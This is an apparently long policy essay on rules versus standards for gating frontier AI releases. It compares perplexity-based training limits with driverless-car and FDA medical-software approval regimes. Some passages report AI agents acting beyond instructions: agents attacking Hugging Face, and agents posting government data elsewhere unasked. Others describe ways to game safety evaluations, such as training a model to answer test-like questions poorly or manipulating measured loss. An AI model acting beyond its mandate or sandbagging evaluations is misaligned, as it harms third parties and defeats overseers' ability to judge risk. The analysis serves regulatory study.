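A test can stop tracking danger without anyone intending it, because training methods change. But developers also know where a line is, or who will judge them, and can use this deliberately. A developer can change its model just enough to pass under a rule, or try to change what the reviewers will ask for under a standard.

### Just below the line

Tax lawyers have the longest experience with people evading a line. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, analyzed the problem in "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999). Suppose a tax rule treats every common transaction correctly but ignores an odd one that hardly anybody uses. If the odd one escapes tax, advisers will start selling it. If 1,000 companies owe $1 million each and five of them happen to use the odd transaction, the government loses $5 million. Once 400 companies use it,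 the loss is $400 million. The drafters can add a rule for the odd transaction, but advisers can then look for transactions that fall just outside the new rule, so the tax code keeps growing.

Weisbach's remedy is to back the rules with an anti-abuse standard, which lets the authorities disregard a transaction that fits the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. American courts had long done something similar. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take some shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it and kept the shares, all within six days. These steps matched the text of the rule on corporate reorganizations, but in 1935 the Supreme Court made her pay because the second company never had any business to do. If people expect this treatment, they have less reason to look for odd transactions, and drafters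 can leave rare cases out of the rules. The drawback is that people with an honest reason to do something unusual face some uncertainty.

Gregory's maneuver is evasion at the margin, which means changing conduct just enough to fall on the permitted side of a line while keeping the substance the line was meant to catch. Such evasion can be common. Many French labor laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. In "Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen counted 416 firms with 49 employees and only 160 with 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. The drop at 50 is much less sharp in payroll records, so some firms probably underreported their workforce rather than hiring fewer people.

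A single company, Nvidia, responded similarly to American export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600. Within weeks the company was offering China the A800, which was limited to 400, and it later offered the H800, a version of its faster H100 with data exchange slowed in the same way. The H800 could calculate as fast as the H100 for most AI work, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

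A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test and drew new lines based mainly on processing power. One line was at 2,400 on the government's scale, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was far slower than the H100 at calculation, so this time the rule did remove much of the capability it targeted. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which helps a trained model respond to users, and the rule didn't limit memory speed. In April 2025, after about a year of sales, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too.

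A developer facing "no release above 70 on test Y" has similar options. It could take dangerous papers out of the training data and bring the score from 72 down to 69, which is what the rule is for. It could also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to give poor answers to questions that look like the test. A company that adopted Weisbach's remedy would add a clause forbidding changes to a model, its training or its testing that are made mainly to lower the score. Somebody would have to judge a developer's purpose, but only in suspicious cases.

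Suspicious cases are harder to find among AI developers than among French firms. When there are thousands of firms, a cluster at 49 employees is unmistakable. If twelve developers each release two flagship models a year, they produce only 24 scores, and three scores of 69 could easily be chance. The authorities would need to examine how a developer trained its model and what its staff wrote about the test.

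### Acting so as to shift the standard

A standard gives developers no fixed number to stay below, but they can act before the requirement is settled, and the regulator may learn from what they do. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that knows how much a precaution is worth to the public but not how much it costs each company. Kaplow's model treated those costs as public knowledge.

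The regulator has to impose the same requirement on every company. Under a rule, it chooses the requirement based on the odds and announces it before the companies act. Under a standard, each company first decides whether to take the precaution, and the regulator decides what "due care" requires after seeing what they did. Companies that fell short then have to take the precaution late, at extra cost.

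Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a safeguard is worth $10 million to the public. It costs a company $4 million if the company's costs are low and $14 million if they are high, and there is a 60% chance that they are low. A rule requiring the safeguard gains

10 − (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14) = $2 million

on average. If the regulator could see each company's costs and ask only the low-cost ones to build the safeguard, the average gain would be 0.6 × 6 = $3.6 million. A standard is attractive because it may recover part of the missing $1.6 million.

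Under a standard, a regulator facing one large company may get no safeguard at all. Suppose that adding the safeguard late costs an extra $7 million. Even a low-cost company would then have to spend $11 million on a safeguard worth $10 million, so a regulator that weighs costs and benefits will not require it. The company can foresee this, so it builds nothing, whatever its costs are. Kotowski and colleagues describe this as a credibility crisis for strict standards and conclude that the regulator would do better to move first with a rule. If adding the safeguard late costs only an extra $1 million, a regulator that knew nothing about the company's costs would expect them to average $9 million and would still demand the safeguard.

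When there are many small companies, none can shift the standard by itself. Each has to guess what the others will do, and the regulator learns something about costs across the industry from the share that take the precaution early. Kotowski and colleagues therefore find that standards do better relative to rules when adjusting late is cheap and the regulator is very unsure about costs. Expensive late adjustment can occasionally help a standard, because companies that fear it reveal more about their costs by their early choices.

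Frontier AI is much closer to the case of one large company. If the three leading developers all decline to build a safeguard, a regulator applying "reasonable precautions" will see that nobody has built it and may infer that it is too expensive. This can happen without a conspiracy, because each developer only has to notice that building the safeguard early would make it compulsory.

Some late changes at a deployment gate also cost much more than others. Adding a filter around a finished model is fairly cheap, but removing dangerous knowledge by leaving papers out of the training data requires retraining the model. A developer that arrives with a finished flagship model in effect pressures the reviewers to approve it, because rejecting it would waste the money spent on training. This is a reason to set rules in advance for whatever is expensive to undo, such as the contents of the training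 data, and to leave the strength of the filters to judgment.

A large developer can also make a standard stricter. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. By his own account, those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Even a purely selfish company might push for a stricter standard if it could meet it more cheaply than its rivals.

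The advantage of rules in this model depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that nobody evades a rule, which leaves out the problem Weisbach had described fifteen years earlier. The second is that the regulator enforces a rule even against a company for which it turns out to be a mistake, because the regulator would be worse off going back on an announced rule. The second assumption does not hold for a company that can rewrite its own thresholds, because its engineers can build an expensive AI model above a threshold and then argue for moving the threshold.

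Companies can also influence a rule while it is being written. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, compare separate rules for each activity with one rule for all of them. In their model, an extra unit of care in an activity costs only the person who runs it but benefits everybody, and the lawmaker believes what lobbyists say. Since lobbying is expensive, each person lobbies only about the rule for their own activity, and always for less care. Suppose a unit of care costs the operator 0.2 and is worth 1 to the public. The lawmaker ought to require more care, but hears only from the operator and requires less. A single rule avoids this bias, because a lobbyist who weakens it also loses protection from everyone else's activities. But it may be badly wrong for any one activity.

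A biological cut-off for frontier models is about as specific as a rule can be, and regulators would need the developers' expertise to write it. A general duty of reasonable care for every dangerous product would be much harder for AI companies to influence in their favor, since it would also protect them from their suppliers, but it would give their engineers little guidance. Mahoney and Sanchirico assume an extremely gullible lawmaker, so a regulator with its own experts could do better with the specific rule than their model predicts.

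### Reasons not to declare a threshold crossed

A company that runs its own gate can find that its model hasn't reached the threshold, which is easier than redesigning the model or lobbying. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the company argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds crossed, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

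Suppose a company would lose $500 million to delays if it declared that a threshold had been crossed. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone will later show it should have declared, which would cost it $1 billion in lost trust and lawsuits. Silence costs $200 million on average, so the company is better off silent. If declaring cost only $100 million, it would be better off declaring. The staff who interpret an ambiguous laboratory trial know what each answer would cost, and this can influence their judgment even if nobody lies.

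Anthropic's argument is hard to dismiss because the company is in effect describing its own incentives, but the argument also supports the policy the company wanted. Anthropic made it easier to declare a threshold met, partly by requiring less of itself when it does. GovAI notes that under the version of the policy adopted in February, crossing the threshold for automated AI research commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which are not hard commitments. In November, Anthropic declared that threshold met. This fits the theory that companies answer more frankly when crossing a threshold requires less of them, though Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it other reasons to be frank.

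OpenAI's experience in August counts against the strongest version of the argument. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August the company determined that Astra "may have critical cyber capabilities", although the finding was burdensome for the company. It applied its strictest security requirements to all work with the model, and a significant number of training and testing jobs had to wait until they met those requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

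The circumstances were unusual, however. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and outside critics were already arguing publicly that a model had reached Critical. OpenAI therefore had much more to lose by staying silent than in the example. A company might behave differently if only its own staff had seen the evidence.

Keeping the consequences severe but having someone outside the company make the finding would also weaken the incentive. An outside evaluator loses nothing if a launch slips. It does need the evidence, though, and it may need the company's permission to publish. In November, METR was free to state its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the evidence behind them to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a legitimate aim, but the public has to take much of the evaluator's reasoning on trust.

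### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that might leave less to judgment. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model has a perplexity of 2 if, on average, it is as unsure of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

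Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, this means a perplexity very close to 2.

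OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 per year since. OpenAI's models would have taken eleven months to pass through the window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier pace but would take about seven weeks at the current one, so developers would need to agree on a limit quickly.

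A limit on perplexity looks like a good rule. Perplexity is a single number that developers already track closely, and it captures improvements in training that a count of computing operations misses. Cotra has called it a natural measure to build limits around, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The condition for going past the limit is much vaguer. A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI has not specified the first cut-off or the evidence that would let a developer pass it, as ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

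Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer can make a model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost. A company needs a high loss to avoid the limit, so it would try to make its model look bad at predicting text.

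A developer can easily change a model's loss per token by dividing text into tokens differently. Suppose the model's total loss on a passage is 140. If the developer divides the passage into 200 tokens, the loss per token is 0.70. With 160 longer tokens, it is about 0.88, although the model predicts the passage just as well. Anthropic already uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so, as Davidmanheim notes, a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

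Better drafting can fix that problem, for example by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, but it can't easily deal with changes to the training itself. A developer whose limit depended on how well its model predicted code could keep some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards, when nobody measures the loss. The A800 was similarly made slower in one part to satisfy a rule.

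Kaplan also objects that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to figures from 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses. In the same figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 first. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart despite being almost three years apart.

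In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity has been rising 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts whether the estimate would carry over, particularly once a cap had made later training the only way to improve models. Developers would then put more effort into that training, so the slowdown could well be smaller.

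Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous as well as evasive, because he expects reinforcement learning to carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A rule that pushed developers toward this kind of training might leave the public worse off than no rule. Besides perplexity, he would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to look weak on all four measures than on one. But measuring the effect on AI research has already required months of argument between Anthropic and METR, so the four measures together would be less like a rule than perplexity alone.

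Both men work for companies the limit would bind. OpenAI proposed a measure on which its own models may look further from the limit than Anthropic's, and Anthropic's scientist criticized it. Working for these companies doesn't make either man wrong, and both companies published figures their competitors can use. But because each company has a stake in the result, neither should choose the test text or the way of counting tokens.

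### When the judge gains from approval

A judge with a stake in the launch can make honest-looking decisions that lean toward release. Take the earlier example in which a dangerous expansion does $50 million of harm and a safe one brings $2 million of benefit. Ignoring small corrections, a neutral reviewer should approve an expansion when its chance of being dangerous, *p*, satisfies

p × 50 < 2,

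which is any chance below 4%. Now suppose that the company receives the whole benefit but expects to pay for only a fifth of any harm, or $10 million. It will approve anything with a chance of danger below 20%. The two judges agree about an expansion with a 1% chance and about one with a 40% chance. They disagree between 4% and 20%, where the evidence will usually be ambiguous and the company's choice easy to defend.

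The same company would also choose a lenient cut-off if it wrote a rule for itself. Writing the rule early still helps somewhat, since the company doesn't yet know which of its models the rule will stop.

A judge with less at stake can check whether real decisions lean this way by reviewing the same evidence. METR did this for one part of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's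 methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR agreed with the conclusion, which is evidence that the report wasn't grossly biased toward release, but its reasons are less reassuring. If the conclusion rested mainly on the model's limited ability, the same report would give much weaker support for releasing a more capable model, and a company used to writing it might not notice. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission, like the August report's rounded "less than two", made the company look somewhat safer than it was. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and secrecy may explain both.

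OpenAI has adopted a safeguard against this lean for one kind of decision. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People still judge the alarm, but the default is to pause. A deployment gate could use the same default and require a reviewer who is still unsure at the deadline to refuse approval.

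### What stopped training in 2026

Both companies have also chosen to delay work they could have continued. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco described this as a pause in general release, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei's essay on the delay to pretraining, and Lotz also reports that pretraining was delayed. The decision therefore affects development, and Anthropic's existing models stay on sale. On the same day OpenAI pointed to its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it presented as harmful to its competitive position. It had announced such pauses in the summer and in September.

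| | What stopped | Reason the company gave | Written criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | In part: the Critical threshold |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | Agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites | None named |
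| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment | None named |

No written threshold appears to have triggered either company's latest halt. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no safety or security incident had caused it. He wanted to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety" (quoted in Rojas). Anthropic had declared its research threshold met only twenty days earlier, and the two decisions may well be connected. But its policy does not require a pause at that threshold, and Amodei did not cite the threshold as the reason.

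OpenAI's September halt followed an incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company stopped training hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' conduct on federal websites. In one case, agents had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The summer pause comes closest to applying a rule, since OpenAI gave the Critical threshold as one of two reasons. But the company had only preliminary evidence about the threshold, and it had already restricted research immediately after the attack.

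These halts are only weak evidence that judges with a stake in release are impartial. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after its announcement, so the delay can't have looked very expensive to its owners. The company was also under pressure from protesters, more than a hundred of whom had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and from a coalition of critics that had just declared it was not a safe AI lab. Caution in November may therefore have helped both its reputation and its sales. A harder test of impartiality would involve a finished model, impatient investors and a danger that only the company's own staff had seen.

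The conditions for starting again are also judgments. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to Nolan, Anthropic may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Outsiders could in principle count these moves, but Anthropic has not published a score that the next model's safeguards must reach, or a test they must pass, before training begins.

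## Staged approval of driverless cars and medical software

Frontier developers make only a few major release decisions a year. Regulators of driverless cars and medical software handle many more cases, and they also allow wider use in stages. Both fields have many rules, as we would expect if frequent, similar decisions favor rules, but people still judge whether a new product is safe enough.

### California's permit stages

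California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2025 and adopted them a year later. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. The table lists the main requirements for ordinary cars, from the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Heavy trucks must drive ten times as many miles.

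| Stage | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | $5 million of insurance or equivalent; a driver in the seat; no paying passengers | Whether the company's safety case is good enough |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver; staff who answer emergency services within 30 seconds; no paying passengers | Whether the safety case is good enough |
| Commercial driverless service | 50,000 more miles without a driver; 30 days' public notice | Whether the testing satisfies the DMV that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" |
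| Major change to the service | 25,000 miles of testing; an updated safety case | The same question about the changed service |

The safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and cover 14 topics, from cybersecurity to what staff do after a crash. A company therefore knows which topics to cover but not what will convince the DMV. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk" and leave the DMV to decide whether a testing application is "sufficient".

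Anyone can check the mileage, but it is weak evidence of safety. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. A system that crashed five times as often would still have about a 60% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. The rules also set no maximum number of crashes over those miles. The company reports its collisions, hard braking and breakdowns, and the DMV weighs them. Much like annawang's waiting period for new models, the 50,000 miles give problems a chance to appear without setting a pass mark.

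The rules are much more exact about which changes need new approval. They list seven: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, different days or hours, a new make or model of vehicle, and the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather. A company can tell on its own whether it is adding freeways. Anthropic requires a new model to have its own published analysis if it is "significantly more capable", a test that takes far more judgment to apply.

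Few companies have reached the commercial stage, so the DMV rarely has to decide whether a whole service is safe enough. Driverless cars get stuck or meet fire engines much more often than that, and the rules for these events are precise. Each month, a company must report where every immobilized car stopped, to four decimal places of latitude and longitude. It also has two minutes to direct its fleet out of an area that emergency officials have closed.

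This roughly fits the frequency argument. But seconds and coordinates are also easy to specify, which may explain the rules just as well. The mileage minimums apply to rare decisions, yet the DMV set fixed numbers for them too, presumably because a round number is easy to write.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had permission to run driverless cars on California's freeways. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, before the current rules took effect. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused these rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble detecting construction zones. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later that year.

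On 5 November, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers both the company's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports.

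The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept offering rides on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

The written criterion the DMV applied is a standard. The rules let it restrict a permit immediately if a service poses an "imminent hazard", defined as an operating condition with "a substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur before anyone can finish investigating the risk. They set no number of entries into closures that would trigger a restriction. The department pointed to "recurring incursions" that earlier corrective measures had not stopped (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent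 hazard" warning*). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody had been hurt in the construction closure. The two sides were describing much the same events, and the DMV had to judge how likely a severe injury was.

A rule based on Waymo's overall safety record would have let its cars stay on the freeway. The company claims an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, so it would easily pass a test that required fewer injury crashes than people have. But an average over all its driving can be good even if the cars handle one situation badly. It also includes only injuries that have already happened, and the DMV was trying to prevent one.

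A rule about the specific fault might have worked better. For example, the DMV could have allowed at most one incursion into a closed work zone per million freeway miles. Waymo would have known the limit and might have lost its permission earlier. But the DMV could hardly have chosen this rule before it knew that construction zones were a weakness, and the required test miles would probably not have revealed that. If a car makes the mistake once in a million freeway miles, 25,000 miles of freeway testing have only about a 2.5% chance of revealing it. A company could also improve its score by driving more miles on freeways with no roadworks.

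California's rule for emergencies also doesn't clearly cover this case. Officials can order a fleet out of an area within two minutes, but only in an emergency, which the rules define as sudden and unexpected. Scheduled roadworks would not normally qualify, so the car has to detect the cones itself.

The decision may still have been a mistake. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways despite the construction problem, the ban moves some passengers into more dangerous cars while it lasts. But the DMV didn't have to shut down Waymo's whole service. In October 2023 it had suspended all the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The 2026 rules expressly let the department limit the roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a company's cars drive, or the size of its fleet. A regulator with these narrower options can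 act on weaker evidence, because a mistaken restriction does less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

The DMV also has firm deadlines. If a company requests a hearing on an immediate restriction within five days, the department has to provide one within 21 days, while the restriction stays in force. But the test for ending the restriction is again a standard. The DMV must lift it once the company's data satisfies the department that the problem is fixed. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timeline. Waymo's engineers have to work out for themselves how reliable the cars must be.

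### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. A minister must pay particular attention to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally".

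British courts have some practice applying the vague-sounding standard "careful and competent," because the law already defines careless driving as driving below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. They have applied that definition to many motorists, but their decisions will help less when a driverless car makes a mistake that a person would rarely make.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, includes a draft statement of ten principles. Vehicles should, among other things, obey traffic laws, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond safely to emergency services. The first principle specifically includes temporary restrictions such as roadworks, so both of Waymo's November incidents would count against the company under the British draft. But the draft doesn't set a number of failures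 that would disqualify a vehicle, so a British minister would have to make much the same judgment as the DMV.

Officials are making the phrase more specific by looking at how a vehicle drives. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority compares an automated lane-keeping system with a person who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner. This benchmark is much clearer than "careful", and stricter than one based on the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk.

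The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. It did not expect British trials to produce enough data for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. About 30,000 people a year are killed or seriously injured on British roads over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or one for every 11 million miles. By a rough calculation, a fleet would have to drive about 33 million miles without any such casualty before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than average. The department adds that collision rates vary by type of road, some police forces' figures have been unreliable, and casualty figures arrive too late for the first approvals.

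California can require a fixed mileage before approval because it doesn't treat the miles as proof of safety. A British target would have been a pass mark for safety, and proving safety takes vastly more driving. A target could also have favored companies that already had large fleets abroad. By January 2025 Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles in the United States with nobody at the wheel, far more than a newcomer could drive in a British trial, though American miles might not be good evidence of safety on British roads.

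When the previous government proposed the human comparison, 56% of respondents agreed with it and 39% disagreed. The Department for Transport received 80 responses to a call for evidence in 2025. Some respondents complained that the comparison was poorly defined or that nobody had a practical way to make it at scale. Others wanted a stricter standard, but companies objected that "higher than careful and competent" had no measurable definition. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

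### Updates to medical software

Software that reads medical scans can improve every time its maker retrains it on new data. In the United States, the maker of a device approved by the most common route normally has to apply again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". That is a standard, and a maker that retrains its software several times a year has to judge each time whether the change meets it.

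The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets makers settle much of this in advance through a predetermined change control plan. It published draft guidance on these plans for AI in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes the three parts of a plan, which are the first three steps here:

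1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the data it will use and the pass marks.
3. It assesses the effects of the changes, including the risks and how it will control them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. If the FDA approves, the maker can make a listed change, run the tests and release the update without a new application, provided the update passes.

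Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan requires any retrained version to find at least 94% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag no more than 8% of healthy ones. A version that scores 95% and 7% can go to hospitals at once. A version that scores 97% and 9% can't, even if its maker believes finding more collapsed lungs is worth the extra false alarms. The maker has to improve it or go back to the FDA.

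The plan also doesn't cover changes that the maker left out of it or tested by a different method. If the maker extends the same program to detect lung cancer, the program has a new medical purpose and needs a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The plans suit improvements that a maker can foresee and measure. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests they may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

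The FDA judges the plan once, under a broad test of safety and effectiveness, and the maker then applies it as a rule. If preparing and reviewing a plan costs an extra $300,000, and a new application for each update would cost $100,000, the plan breaks even after three updates. Because the savings depend on how often one product changes rather than how many similar products there are, a rule can be worthwhile even for a unique device. This extends the frequency prediction beyond Kaplow's example of dry cleaners, who all handled the same solvents.

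The arrangement also addresses a weakness of frontier safety frameworks. The maker proposes its own pass marks and has a reason to make them easy, but the FDA must accept them, and the maker can't lower them alone when an update fails. The approach may not be specific to AI, since King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* mentions an August 2024 draft that extends it to devices without AI.

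### The cost of being first

A maker with an entirely new kind of device can't rely on earlier decisions. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern measured how much this delays FDA approval of high-risk medical devices. The first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the others. Stern estimated that such a delay adds up to more than 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be first with a new type of device, as one would expect if the delay is harder for them to finance.

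Stern found that approval times had little to do with technological novelty, so the difficulty of assessing new technology doesn't seem to be the main reason pioneers wait longer. Approval times fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to arise because nobody has settled what evidence the agency wants. FDA guidelines aren't binding as regulations are, but they can still spare applicants and reviewers from working out the same requirements repeatedly, as Kaplow expected of an agency's public statements.

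The study doesn't establish that publishing guidelines earlier would save as much time. The FDA probably writes them for devices it already understands fairly well, and it might have started approving those faster anyway. A poor guideline could also speed up the approval of dangerous devices.

Pioneers go through a longer review while the regulator learns how to assess their product, and competitors then benefit from what it learned. This gives a company some reason to let another go first, and gives the regulator a reason to promptly publish what it learns. A seven-month delay would be far more serious for a frontier AI developer than for most device makers, because a developer releasing two flagship models a year would have its next model ready before the regulator had approved the first.

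### Where general-purpose models differ

Driverless cars and medical devices have limited uses. In California, a company has to specify the roads, speeds and weather its driverless cars can handle, and test them throughout that range. A medical device has a stated purpose. By contrast, people use a general-purpose AI model to write wedding speeches, debug software and ask about pathogens, and they keep finding new uses after release. Fifty thousand test conversations would cover only a small part of these uses and could easily miss the dangerous ones.

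California's list of seven changes works because a car drives on a new type of road or at a higher top speed only when its maker decides it should. But a developer who retrains an AI model to be better at chemistry homework may unintentionally make it better at planning a poisoning too. A change control plan would permit the retraining if the model passed the homework tests, unless the plan also included a test for poisons.

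A general-purpose model is also harder to compare with a careful and competent person. Examiners know what good driving looks like, and a regulator could compare a model that only checks tax returns with a good accountant. But no human profession answers any question from millions of people at once. Even if each answer were as careful as an expert's, a general-purpose model could give dangerous help to far more people than an expert would ever meet.

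Waymo's cars entered closed work zones more than a dozen times before the November ban, which gave regulators a fairly clear warning. Unlike a car in a work zone, an AI model can face deliberate deception. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will hide their purpose and look for gaps in its filters, and the first failure anyone notices may be an attack. A company can then cut off a model that runs on its own computers about as quickly as Waymo took its cars off the freeway, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

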